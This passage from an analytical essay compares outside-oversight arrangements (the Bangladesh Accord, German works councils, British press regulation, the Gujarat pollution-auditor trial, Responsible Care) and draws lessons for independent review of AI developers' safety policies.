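Each renewal also lets a company leave. Hugo Boss and the Polish group LPP did not renew their participation in the Pakistan program in 2026, according to FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord on Rana Plaza anniversary*. Inspectors had found blocked or lockable exits at suppliers to both companies. Hugo Boss said its own audits would continue.

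Campaigners protested outside a Hugo Boss store in London, and unions criticized the company for months. In October it announced that it would rejoin the Pakistan accord on January 1, 2027, according to Textalks' *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027* (2026). Public pressure can evidently bring a company back into a binding agreement, but here it took about a year, and in the meantime the unions could not hold Hugo Boss to the accord's rules.

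### What the inspections achieved

By May 2021, inspectors had made more than 38,000 visits, and factories had corrected more than 120,000 fire, building and electrical hazards over the previous five years. Nearly 200 factories had lost their contracts over poor safety, so brands carried out the threat the system depended on. Fair Wear's *Update on RMG Sustainability Council RSC in Bangladesh* (2020) reported that factories had completed 91% of the required repairs.

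By August 31, 2026, the program had grown to cover 1,759 factories in Bangladesh with 2.8 million workers. Inspectors had recorded almost 294,000 safety problems in more than 76,000 inspections, and average progress on repairs was 81%. New factories and new kinds of inspection add problems that nobody has had time to fix, so the lower percentage does not necessarily mean that factories had become slower at repairs. But hundreds of factories still had outstanding hazards 13 years after Rana Plaza.

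These figures count repairs, not injuries or deaths prevented. A missing sign and a failing column can each count as one problem, although only the second could kill hundreds of people. The figures also don't include an estimate of what would have happened without the Accord. Bangladesh's government had its own fire safety plan, other brands ran a separate program, and every factory owner had seen what happened at Rana Plaza. The repairs are substantial, and binding deadlines plausibly explain many of them, but the counts cannot show how many resulted from the arbitration clause.

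### The Alliance

In 2013, Walmart, Gap, Target and other North American companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead of joining the Accord. Paton calls the Alliance less constraining. It also inspected factories, but companies led it, and unions did not have the equal share of control they had under the Accord. The Alliance disbanded in 2018.

Engineers from the two groups agreed on inspection standards that were substantively the same, so the programs differed mainly in who ran them and who could enforce them. Both might require the same fire door, but the unions could take an Accord brand to arbitration if it did nothing about a missing one.

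A simple comparison of the two groups' repair rates would be a misleading measure of the value of outside control. Companies chose which group to join, so the groups may have differed in their suppliers and in how much they already spent on safety. If a factory sold to brands in both groups, either group could have prompted its repairs.

Michael Posner, a professor of ethics and finance at New York University, credited both groups with making rival companies cooperate and take more responsibility for their suppliers. The Alliance may have done good, but it also gave companies that disliked binding arbitration a respectable alternative. If a few AI developers accepted a joint panel, the others could likewise set up a company-led body with similar technical standards but no outsider with the power to enforce them.

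### German works councils

German law goes further than the Accord by letting a neutral person break a deadlock over the content of a rule. Employees elect a works council to represent them within a company. The council has a right of co-determination on some subjects, which means the employer needs its agreement, as Hogan Lovells' *Works Constitution in Germany* (2025) explains. Under section 87 of the *Works Constitution Act* (2001), these subjects include rules for preventing workplace accidents where the law leaves the employer a choice.

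Suppose the law requires a warehouse to train its staff in safety but does not specify how. The employer wants a short online course, and the works council wants practical training twice a year. The employer may not introduce its course while they disagree, and the council can ask a labor court to stop it if it tries.

Either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side usually appoints two or three members, and the neutral chair is usually a labor judge, according to *Conciliation committee (works council)*. Under section 76 of the Act, the chair abstains from the first vote. If there is no majority, the committee discusses the matter further and votes again, with the chair voting. The result binds both sides as if they had agreed to it, though a labor court can review whether the committee exceeded its discretion.

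| | Bangladesh Accord, 2013 | German conciliation committee |
|---|---|---|
| Two sides | Brands and unions | Employer and works council |
| Neutral chair | ILO representative without a vote | Usually a labor judge, who can break a tie |
| Deadlock over a breach or the meaning of a rule | Arbitration | Usually a matter for the labor courts |
| Deadlock over a new rule | More negotiation | Binding decision on certain subjects |
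| Legal basis | Contract with an expiry date | Statute |

The chair's delayed vote is useful for a joint panel because it gives both sides a chance to settle first, when each knows that the chair may soon side with the other. The chair has also heard the whole discussion, whereas the arbitrators in the Accord cases had to start with written submissions. The main disadvantage is that the outcome may depend on one person, so the choice of chair is very important. In Germany, a labor court appoints the chair if the two sides cannot agree.

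The German rules alone would not give the public a say over an AI safety policy. Works council members are employees, so both sides of the committee are insiders, and usually only the chair comes from outside. The council's right covers the health and safety of the workforce, while the main dangers that AI safety policies address, such as help with biological weapons, fall mostly on other people. A legislature that wanted to use this procedure for AI would have to give some seats to outsiders and extend it to public safety.

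## The British press: a mixed code committee and the freedom to refuse

Most British newspapers follow the Editors' Code of Practice, which covers matters such as accuracy, privacy and the treatment of children. The committee that writes the code has ten editors, three lay members and two officials from the regulator. Publishers must approve any change before the regulator can adopt it. In 2013 the main political parties agreed on a model in which an independent board would control the code. Joining was voluntary, and most national publishers refused.

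### How the Editors' Code changes

The regulator is the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which began work in September 2014. Publishers join it by contract and promise to follow the code. Anyone may suggest an amendment, and the Editors' Code of Practice Committee consults the public every three years, but the committee decides which suggestions to pursue.

Publishers pay for the system through the Regulatory Funding Company, which collects their fees and appoints the committee, according to Ponsford (2014), in *Telegraph's Murdoch MacLennan and Mail editor Dacre take press regulation roles*. A separate panel chooses the three lay members. Under IPSO's *Articles of Association of Independent Press Standards Organisation C.I.C* (2019), that panel consists of three independent people, two people with senior publishing experience (one of them a serving editor), and IPSO's chair.

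The articles of the Regulatory Funding Company (2022) limit independent members to one third of the committee but set no minimum. Independent members hold three of the fifteen seats. IPSO's chair and chief executive also sit on the committee, but the company doesn't define them as independent because they are officers of the regulator. If the committee decided by simple majority, the three independent members and the two IPSO officials would need the votes of three editors.

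After the committee proposes a change, the company's directors consult the publishers. The directors may approve the change only if they reasonably believe the publishers have reached a consensus, or if it wins at least 66% of the votes cast, both overall and in at least two sectors of the industry. Publishers with just over a third of the votes can therefore block a stricter rule that the whole committee supports.

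The change then goes to IPSO's board, which has seven independent directors and five from the industry. None may be a serving editor. The independent directors can refuse a looser rule even if every industry director supports it, which is more power than any outsider has over an AI developer's safety policy. But the board can only adopt or refuse what the editors have drafted and the publishers have approved, so it cannot impose a stricter rule. It also cannot vote at a meeting unless at least two industry directors attend, so four of the five could prevent a vote by staying away.

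### The 2025 change to the clause on children

Clause 6 of the code restricts how journalists obtain information about a child's welfare. It used to require consent from a "custodial parent or similarly responsible adult". A woman complained about an article in the *South Wales Argus* that quoted a father, and IPSO found it unclear whether he qualified under that wording. The committee investigated and replaced "custodial parent" with "an adult with legal parental responsibility", according to the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *History of the Code*. The new text took effect in January 2025.

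A member of the public brought about this change to the code by complaining about an article. IPSO's ruling on her complaint left the committee with a drafting problem. The committee does not credit its lay members or a public consultation with the change. The lay members may have influenced the wording in discussion, but the ruling is enough to explain why the committee acted.

In the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *Editors' Code of Practice to be reviewed in public consultation* (2026), the committee's chairman, *Telegraph* editor Chris Evans, said the revision strengthened the protection of children. That is debatable, because separated parents in England usually both keep legal responsibility for a child, so a father who lives elsewhere can now probably give consent that an editor might have doubted under the old wording. But the new text may exclude some adults who care for a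 child without legal responsibility. The revision is therefore hard to classify as a loosening or a tightening, as are Anthropic's edits to its threshold for automated research.

Public submissions may have mattered more in January 2021, when the committee added mental health to the privacy clause after a consultation. However, the committee says the addition emphasized protection that the code already offered.

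A larger revision in December 2015 created a separate clause on reporting suicide, addressed headlines that their articles do not support, and added gender identity to the discrimination clause. It was the first revision since lay members joined the committee, which agreed to it unanimously, according to the News Media Association's *Editors' Code of Practice Revised*. The lay members may have persuaded the editors, or the editors may already have wanted the changes. The committee has published minutes of its meetings since 2010, so outsiders can look for evidence of the lay members' influence. Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group publishes a comparable record of its advice on policy changes.

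### The model that followed the Leveson Inquiry

The government set up the Leveson Inquiry in 2011 after revelations that journalists at the *News of the World* had hacked people's phones. Since 2004 the code had barred journalists from obtaining or publishing material by intercepting phone messages, unless the public interest justified it. The main problem was that journalists ignored this rule, so outside control of amendments would have done little about phone hacking. Sir Joseph Pilling, who reviewed IPSO in 2016, found few criticisms of the code's contents and recommended leaving the committee in charge of it.

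Even so, Lord Justice Leveson, who led the inquiry, recommended in November 2012 that editors lose the final decision on the code. The regulator's board would adopt the code and take responsibility for it, with advice from a committee that could include serving editors. Editors discussing the report at a London restaurant found this unacceptable, according to a leaked document that the New Statesman (2013) described.

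The parties put their version into a Royal Charter, a formal document that the monarch grants on the advice of ministers. Inforrm (2013), a media law blog, compared the March 2013 wording with the final October text.

| Version | Who controls the code | Editors' place on the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Leveson, November 2012 | The regulator's board | May be members, as advisers |
| Draft charter, March 2013 | The committee drafts, and the board approves or sends back with reasons | One third, with journalists and independent members holding the rest |
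| Final charter, October 2013 | The regulator's board | May be members, but their part is not "decisive" |
| IPSO, since 2014 | The committee drafts, publishers approve, and the board adopts or refuses | Two thirds |

The March draft let the board approve the code or send it back to the committee, while the final version let the board decide the code's content. The final version also dropped the guarantee of committee seats for working journalists and independent members, and the requirement that the committee consult the public every two years.

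Publishers had petitioned for their own charter, but a committee of the Privy Council, which advises the monarch, would not recommend it, according to DCMS's *Explanatory Note Final Draft Royal Charter* (2013). The political parties' charter took effect on October 30, 2013. It provided for the Press Recognition Panel, which checks whether a regulator meets 29 criteria but does not regulate newspapers itself.

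### How publishers stayed out

IPSO refused to apply for recognition. The Panel recognized a new regulator, Impress, on October 25, 2016, but Impress's members were mostly small publishers. The News Media Association, which represents larger publishers, challenged the decision in court and lost. According to *Up to standard*, Impress had been willing to use the Editors' Code, but the publishers' funding company owned the copyright. Impress wrote its own code instead.

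IPSO was still operating without recognition in October 2026, as Press Gazette's *Huw Edwards loses Daily Mail complaint and bemoans IPSO 'travesty'* (2026) noted. Some publishers have also refused to join IPSO. The *Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the *Evening Standard* and *The Independent* handle complaints themselves, according to Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors' Code breaches in 2025* (2026).

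Parliament had expected some reluctance. Under the Crime and Courts Act 2013, publishers outside a recognized regulator risked exemplary damages or costs awards in defamation, privacy and harassment cases, as 5RB's *Press Recognition Panel established* explains. The general rule on costs, in section 40, was that a publisher that had not joined would pay the claimant's legal costs even if it won, while one that had joined would not pay them even if it lost. Courts could make exceptions, including when the regulator's arbitration service could not have settled the dispute.

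Suppose a libel case costs each side £300,000 (an invented figure) and the loser normally pays both sides' costs. The table shows the publisher's total legal costs, excluding damages.

| Rule | Publisher wins | Publisher loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | £0 | £600,000 |
| Section 40, publisher has joined | £0 | £300,000 |
| Section 40, publisher has not joined | £600,000 | £600,000 |

If the publisher won half its cases, its average cost would be £150,000 inside a recognized regulator and £600,000 outside. A newspaper that often faced lawsuits would have had a strong reason to join. But section 40 needed a minister's order to take effect, and no minister made one. Parliament repealed the section in the Media Act 2024.

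Without section 40, publishers lost very little by refusing. In the earlier example, the company's ideal rule was 3 and the deciding body chose 5.5 on average. If the company can stay outside, it keeps its rule at 3, so it joins only if membership is worth more than the 2.5 points it would give up. The charter did not give large publishers enough reason to accept the board's power over the code. They could also point to IPSO as a regulator of their own, much as retailers that rejected the Bangladesh Accord could point to the Alliance.

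No minister activated Section 40, so nobody can know whether its incentive would have worked. Publishers could have kept refusing and fought the provision in court, or IPSO could have changed just enough to qualify.

### Press freedom and the reformers' reply

Publishers argue that newspapers cannot hold the government to account if the state has a role in regulating them. The Independent reported before IPSO's launch that its members were likely to see the Panel as a precedent for state regulation. The argument is still current. *Why Hugh Grant is the last person Burnham should listen to* (Dinnage, 2026) described the actor's long campaign for press reform as an attempt to censor newspapers.

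The industry also defends the editors' majority on practical grounds. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee argues in its *FAQ's* that a voluntary system depends on universal compliance and would collapse if editors disowned the code. It adds on its *About us* page that editors can follow the spirit of a voluntary code in a way that a legalistic, statutory one would not allow. People tend to follow rules they helped to write, but phone hacking happened under a code written entirely by editors.

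Reformers reply that the charter kept politicians at a distance. The Panel judges the regulator rather than individual articles. Changing the charter takes a two-thirds majority in the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish Parliament, plus the unanimous agreement of the Panel's board. Hacked Off, which campaigns for victims of press abuse, said the system posed no threat to freedom of expression. The reformers' argument is persuasive for the charter as written, though a future Parliament could probably remove its protections with an ordinary law.

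The publishers' case was stronger against section 40, under which a newspaper could have published a true story, won in court and still paid both sides' costs. Reformers had a serious reason for the provision, since few ordinary people can afford to sue a large publisher. But it put financial pressure on newspapers to join a system the state had designed.

Reformers also deny that IPSO is independent. LabourList's *Press regulation is the simplest test of whether Starmer will govern* (2026) calls it a complaints handler controlled by publishers and objects that it has never fined or investigated a title. The claim about investigations must refer to formal standards investigations, because IPSO investigated 555 complaints in 2025 and upheld 53. The article argues that Parliament should make independent regulation compulsory for national newspapers, and it blames the delay on advisers who tell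 prime ministers not to upset the press. Mortimer's *The British Press Has Been Given 'Virtual Impunity' for Bad Behaviour* (2025) reports that the Panel warned that newspapers had "virtual impunity".

### What applies to AI developers

An AI developer has a much weaker claim to freedom from the state than a newspaper does. If ministers could influence a newspaper's rules, they might use those rules to suppress reporting about themselves. A government agency that required more frequent tests for bioweapons capabilities would gain no similar control over public debate. The same concern applies to rules about what a model may say on political subjects, but a law on safety policies could leave those rules out.

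The code committee is a poor model for a joint panel because it has too few lay members to block a draft. IPSO's board has an independent majority, so it is a better model for preventing developers from loosening their safety policies.

If AI developers set up their own overseer, a body like the Recognition Panel could also check for the public whether it was independent, without reviewing each safety policy. The British experience suggests that recognition has to bring a benefit developers want, such as protection from some lawsuits or access to government contracts. Legislators should also write the starting date of any penalty into the law, since ministers who hope for AI investment may be as reluctant to activate it as ministers who feared bad headlines were.

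AI oversight would also need a way to discover faults in the rules without relying on complaints. The woman who complained about the *South Wales Argus* knew about the article and could show IPSO where the code was unclear. If a developer loosens a security rule, the people it endangers usually won't know about the change, so an overseer that waits for complaints may receive none until after an accident.

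## When outside oversight constrains a company

Outside oversight constrains a company when it makes the company keep a rule it would otherwise have dropped or adopt one it would have refused. The table compares ten arrangements on the five questions introduced earlier.

| Arrangement | Who may propose | What it covers | Who decides | Rule in the meantime | What makes it stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
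| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Main policy, but not the roadmap | Board, after consulting the trust | Old text until the board acts | Trust's power to elect directors |
| OpenAI | Not specified | Preparedness Framework | Chief executive or a designee | New text once management adopts it | Board's power to reverse a decision |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | The framework the law requires | Developer | New text | Fines for breaking the law's duties |
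| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, with recommendations from the Board | Rules raised by a case or by Meta | Meta | Whichever Meta chooses | Public pressure |
| Electricity standards | Industry drafters, or FERC by order | Grid reliability | FERC, which can reject but not rewrite | Old standard | Statute and fines |
| Stock exchange rules | Exchanges or the SEC | Exchanges' own rules | SEC | Old rule, except for fast-track changes | Statute and registration |
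| Nuclear plants | Operator | Changes that weaken emergency plans or meet one of eight criteria | NRC | Old plan or design | License |
| Bangladesh Accord, 2013 | Brands or unions | Factory safety program | Arbitrators for breaches, nobody for new terms | Old text until it expires | Contract that courts can enforce |
| German works councils | Employer or works council | Subjects listed in the statute | Committee with a neutral chair | Old rule | Statute |
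| Editors' Code | Code committee, on anyone's suggestion | Newspapers' conduct | Publishers and IPSO's board, each with a veto | Old code | Contract that publishers can refuse to sign |

There is no public example of an outsider stopping an AI developer from changing its safety policy. Outsiders have overridden companies in some of the other industries. NERC's board, for instance, adopted a cold weather standard that the industry had voted down, and the SEC eventually rejected the clearing corporation's dividend plan.

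Ten cases can refute a general claim about oversight but cannot prove one. For example, if outsiders constrained a company without a supposedly necessary condition, that condition was not necessary. The cases are also not a random sample, because investigators and journalists document failures more fully than routine successes.

### Which text, and who labels the changes

Oversight plausibly works only if it covers the document that contains the company's actual rules or commitments. Anthropic can change its roadmap without consulting its trust, OpenAI announced its main safeguards in website posts after the Hugging Face attack, and Meta rewrote its hateful conduct rules without changing the Oversight Board's charter. The exception is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release regardless of what any document says. Power over a company's conduct can therefore replace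 power over its documents, but only if the overseer applies its own standard. Meta's Oversight Board has power over posts but still had to judge them largely by the rules Meta had rewritten.

A company can classify its own changes first, provided that an outsider sees each label in time and can overturn it. The NRC could not screen every change for the nuclear operators, and stock exchanges label their own changes, which the SEC can then suspend. The outside check is needed because developers often leave weakened commitments out of their own accounts, as Zhu found, and Southern California Edison's screening at San Onofre missed many changes of method.

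Nuclear regulators have too much material to review, but this is hardly a problem in AI. Zhu traced an average of about 59 commitments per pair of policies, and a competent reviewer could read all of them in a few days.

### The old rule during a dispute

A company that can apply a looser rule while outsiders are still objecting may get what it wants before the dispute is decided. German employers cannot introduce a safety rule while it is disputed, and an exchange normally has to wait for the SEC's approval before changing its rules. But the clearing corporation's owners kept the benefit of their plan for eighteen months after a court found the SEC's approval inadequate.

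The same default also keeps weak rules in place, as it did for the almost three years between FERC's order on solar and wind plants and enforcement of the stronger standard. It therefore helps only when a proposed change would loosen the rules.

### Money and appointment

Most people would expect an overseer to be lenient if the company chooses and pays it. This is the only condition that researchers have tested in a randomized trial.

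#### Auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential have to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The rules limited auditors to three years in a row at the same plant, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But plants that reported a payment paid 24,000 rupees per audit on average, well below the estimated cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking all of them.

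In Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. Of 473 plants, 233 received the new system and 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
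- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

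Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from selecting better auditors.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Better information probably had the most effect on the dirtiest plants because they were the most likely to face a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a violation was less than one and a half times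 the limit.

The trial tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution levels jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, for example, an auditor could accept the higher pay and still take a bribe.

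The regulator began requiring random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. It also adopted a predetermined fee, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

The result applies best to testing AI models. A second team could repeat a sample of an assessor's tests on the same version of a model, much as the engineers repeated the pollution readings. The result applies less well to judgments about policy, because no instrument can measure whether a new threshold is too lenient. The market for assessors is also far smaller. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while OpenAI has four outside assessors, one of which mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers. A random draw from so few organizations would often pick one with a conflict of interest or the wrong skills.

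The plants in Gujarat also could not raise their own pollution limits, whereas an AI developer can rewrite its safety policy. If an honest auditor would notice the developer breaking a rule, the developer might weaken the rule instead.

#### Capture

An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company has a lot to gain from a friendly overseer, while each member of the public has too little at stake to watch closely. Capture differs from control that an industry has from the start, as on the British code committee, where editors hold most of the seats by design.

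Overseers can lose their independence without being bribed. Auditors in Gujarat needed plants to hire them again. The lawyer who held the tie-breaking share at Giant Food took a job from one of the families whose deadlocks he was supposed to break. The SEC relied on the clearing corporation's own analysis when it approved the corporation's plan. In AI, job offers and reliance on developers for information are probably bigger dangers than fees, because developers most want to hire the people best able to judge a frontier model, and they run most of the tests themselves.

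OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols for embedded assessors. Cooling-off periods normally require a person to wait before moving between an overseer and the company it oversees. They reduce the incentive to be lenient, but may also deter good candidates who expect to work in the industry later.

Capture is hard to detect, because an overseer that always agrees with a company may be captured or may simply think the company is right. The trial in Gujarat suggests testing for capture by having a second reviewer re-examine some of the first one's decisions without knowing the outcome. A fifth of the decisions would be too small a sample in AI. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in about three years, so a fifth would be only one or two revisions. A second reviewer could examine every revision instead.

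Overseers can depend on a company's money, but the company should not be able to withhold payment after a decision it dislikes. Meta is the only contributor to the Oversight Board's trust, and the Board has still overruled and publicly criticized it. Brands paid for the inspections under the Bangladesh Accord, and the inspectors recorded hundreds of thousands of hazards. In both cases, the company could not withhold payment in response to a decision. This suggests that discretion over payment matters more than the source of the money. The trial in Gujarat does not settle this point, because its central fund used money that the researchers had raised.

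### Access to evidence

The information overseers can get limits what they can judge. The figures Meta gave its Board on Community Notes were too general for the Board to analyze the program, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. But Ryan Greenblatt, who had no access to Anthropic, still recognized that the company's exception for insiders weakened its security standard. He needed inside information only to judge how large the change was.

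Access also does little for an overseer without time or experience. The NRC's inspectors had Edison's file on the San Onofre steam generators but found nothing significant.

Placing the burden of proof on the company can partly make up for missing evidence. A company that has to justify a looser rule hurts its own case by withholding data. The SEC, for example, eventually rejected the clearing corporation's plan for lack of information. This works only when the company is making the request. Outsiders who want a stricter rule need evidence that the present one is dangerous, and the company usually holds that evidence.

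### Enforcement

Several AI developers have published safety policies that no outsider can enforce, and Anthropic describes its own as a voluntary framework. The American chemical industry tried something similar, and the results can be measured.

#### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, created Responsible Care in 1989. Public trust in the industry had fallen, particularly after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices between them. Under the codes, companies had to reduce waste, for example, but not by any set amount. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and no third party had to check. The association could expel a member but had never done so for poor compliance.

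King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry:

relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

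They standardized this difference so that they could compare facilities. A company improved if its relative emissions fell from one year to the next.

Members improved more slowly than nonmembers. The dirtier companies were more likely to have joined, after allowing for size and type of business. The negative effect of membership was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. That comparison depends mostly on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it is a weak test. The models explained little of the variation in emissions. The study is therefore better evidence that the program failed to help its members than that it made them worse.

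Emissions fell faster across the industry after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn attention to companies outside it. They also say membership can work as a smoke screen, because companies that follow a common code look alike to outsiders.

AI safety policies share the main weaknesses of Responsible Care. Developers choose their own targets, judge most of their own results and face no expulsion for doing badly. Poor performance would also be harder to discover. Chemical plants had to report their emissions to the government, but no public database records how close an AI model came to causing a catastrophe. However, public criticism may have more effect on AI developers. There are only a few leading ones, compared with roughly 160 members of Responsible Care by 1996, and each attracts far more attention than a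 mid-sized chemical company.

Even a trade association that wanted to punish its members might be unable to. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another. AI developers that agreed to police each other's safety policies would face the same limit, which is another reason to give the power to penalize to a public agency or to authorize the developers' penalties by statute.

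Nuclear power offers a more encouraging example of self-regulation. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants, and by the time of the study it had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered the plant to shut down. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King writes that effective programs rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government action, check compliance impartially and have forums for negotiating new rules. A joint panel would provide the forum, but the pressure has to come from outside it.

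#### When companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to learn when a promise of self-regulation leads to better compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promises.

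The study compares facilities that differed in many ways, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the trial in Gujarat. The companies it covers already had to obey a detailed law, which AI developers mostly do not. Its conclusion that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement therefore probably applies at least as strongly to AI. Given the finding about threats, a government that wants sincere safety policies might do better to inspect every developer regularly than to demand a promise from one it has just caught misbehaving.

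Meta has carried out many of the Oversight Board's recommendations without having to, which makes it the main counterexample to the claim that only enforceable decisions matter. But advice works best when a company is willing or undecided, as Meta was about its policy on the word "shaheed". Enforcement matters when a company has already decided to do something its overseer opposes.

### The cost of leaving

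Enforcement has little effect if a company can opt out. Most national newspapers in Britain stayed out of the recognized system of press regulation with almost no consequences, and some clothing retailers formed the Alliance rather than accept the Accord's arbitration. Electricity companies, by contrast, can't opt out of FERC's authority.

Purely advisory bodies are easy to remove. The chemical industry abolished its Public Advisory Panel, whose members could question companies about Responsible Care. In *Environmental Ethics*, a man who served on the panel for seven years treats its abolition as a sign of the industry's weak commitment. He writes that self-regulation can achieve part of what government regulation does but leaves companies room for abuse. He is one disappointed participant, and the industry may have had other reasons, but the panel's advisory role gave it no power to prevent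 its abolition.

Hugo Boss does not fit the claim well. It was free to leave the Pakistan accord, but agreed to rejoin after months of protest. Even when leaving is legal, campaigners can sometimes make it worse for a company than staying. They had an advantage in the clothing industry because shoppers can easily switch brands. A government or large business that has built its systems around one AI model cannot switch as quickly.

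### Decisions in time

Late decisions often fail to constrain a company. Arbitrators took almost 14 months just to accept the first Accord claim, and a company that loosens its AI policy can wait up to 30 days to tell California why. OpenAI's committee can stop releases, but the attack on Hugging Face happened before any release.

But when the old rule stays in force during review, as it does until FERC acts, a slow reviewer mostly inconveniences a company that wants a weaker rule. Speed is essential when the old rule is too weak, when a new rule takes effect before the review, or when a company is about to do something irreversible.

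A review can also start too late. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, and much of the text dated from 2023. By then, any delay held up valuable work. A policy could instead require outsiders and insiders to agree on the safeguards for each level when a model reaches the level below it. Both sides would have time to argue, and neither would yet know which product the rule would block.

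### Where the conditions conflict

Independence conflicts with expertise. The inspector who reviewed Edison's file had no reason to favor the company, but he was fresh out of college and ill-equipped to question its engineers. In AI, most people with the right experience have worked for a developer, hope to work for one or own shares in one.

Longer assignments help, and Duflo and colleagues suggest them for fields where an auditor must spend time learning a client's business. If an assessor needs four months to learn how a developer trains and tests its models, that takes up a third of a one-year assignment but only a ninth of a three-year one. The developer should not be able to end or renew the assignment, because a long relationship that depends on the developer's goodwill would make capture more likely. People with a financial interest can still explain the technology to the deciding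 body, as long as they have no vote.

Outside review also delays safety fixes that look like loosenings, although stricter rules can take effect at once. Suppose a developer finds that its test for bioweapons capabilities is unreliable and wants to replace it with a better one. Under a strict reading, dropping the old test removes a duty. The developer could add the new test immediately and keep running the old one until the reviewers agreed to drop it. It would pay for some duplicate testing, but the better test would not be delayed. Keeping the old rule in force does not work if the rule itself creates a danger, for example by requiring staff to produce hazardous information. Such cases would need the emergency procedure.

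Overseers who see confidential evidence usually cannot publish it. Publishing how reliable the overseers are can partly make up for this. In Gujarat, the regulator received summaries of auditors' accuracy after the first year, but not the results for individual plants. A second team of AI assessors could similarly report how often its results matched the first team's, without describing a dangerous capability or the test that revealed it.

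The hardest problem is making it difficult to leave without discouraging companies from joining. A developer that can never withdraw has good reason not to sign, and competitors that stay out gain an advantage. A long notice period is a reasonable compromise. If withdrawal took effect only after two years, and the joint panel kept its powers until then, a developer could not leave in order to release a particular model, but it could still leave an arrangement that had become unworkable. The notice period would have to be in a contract or charter that the developer could not change alone. A statute would not depend on companies choosing to join, but a legislature would have to pass it.

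### Necessary and helpful conditions

Outsiders need less power to stop a company from loosening a rule than to make it adopt a stricter one. The classification below assumes that the company opposes the outsiders, since a company that agrees with them needs little constraint.

| Condition | To stop a loosening | To obtain a tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over the text or the conduct it governs | Necessary | Necessary |
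| Outside power to overturn the company's classification | Necessary if some changes are exempt from review | Of little use |
| Old rule stays in force during a dispute | Necessary for irreversible steps, otherwise helpful | Harmful |
| Company has no discretion over overseers' pay or appointment | Helpful | Helpful |
| Access to evidence | Helpful if the company has the burden of proof | Necessary in most cases |
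| Enforceable decisions | Necessary | Necessary |
| Leaving costs more than complying | Necessary | Necessary |
| Decisions in time | Helpful if the old rule stays in force | Necessary |

Independence helps an oversight body constrain a company, but it isn't essential, since Meta's Oversight Board has ruled against Meta, which funds it. The degree of dependence still matters. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't be expected to block a change that the executives who appoint it want.

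The evidence is strongest for independence and much weaker for the conditions marked as necessary. A randomized trial in Gujarat supports independence, while the case for enforcement rests on Responsible Care, two observational studies and a few disputes. Statutes usually provide both enforcement and costly exit, so the cases cannot show how well either would work alone. The reasoning for both conditions is still simple. A company that can ignore a ruling, or abolish the body that issued it, will comply only when it is willing to, even if the overseer is independent, well informed and right.
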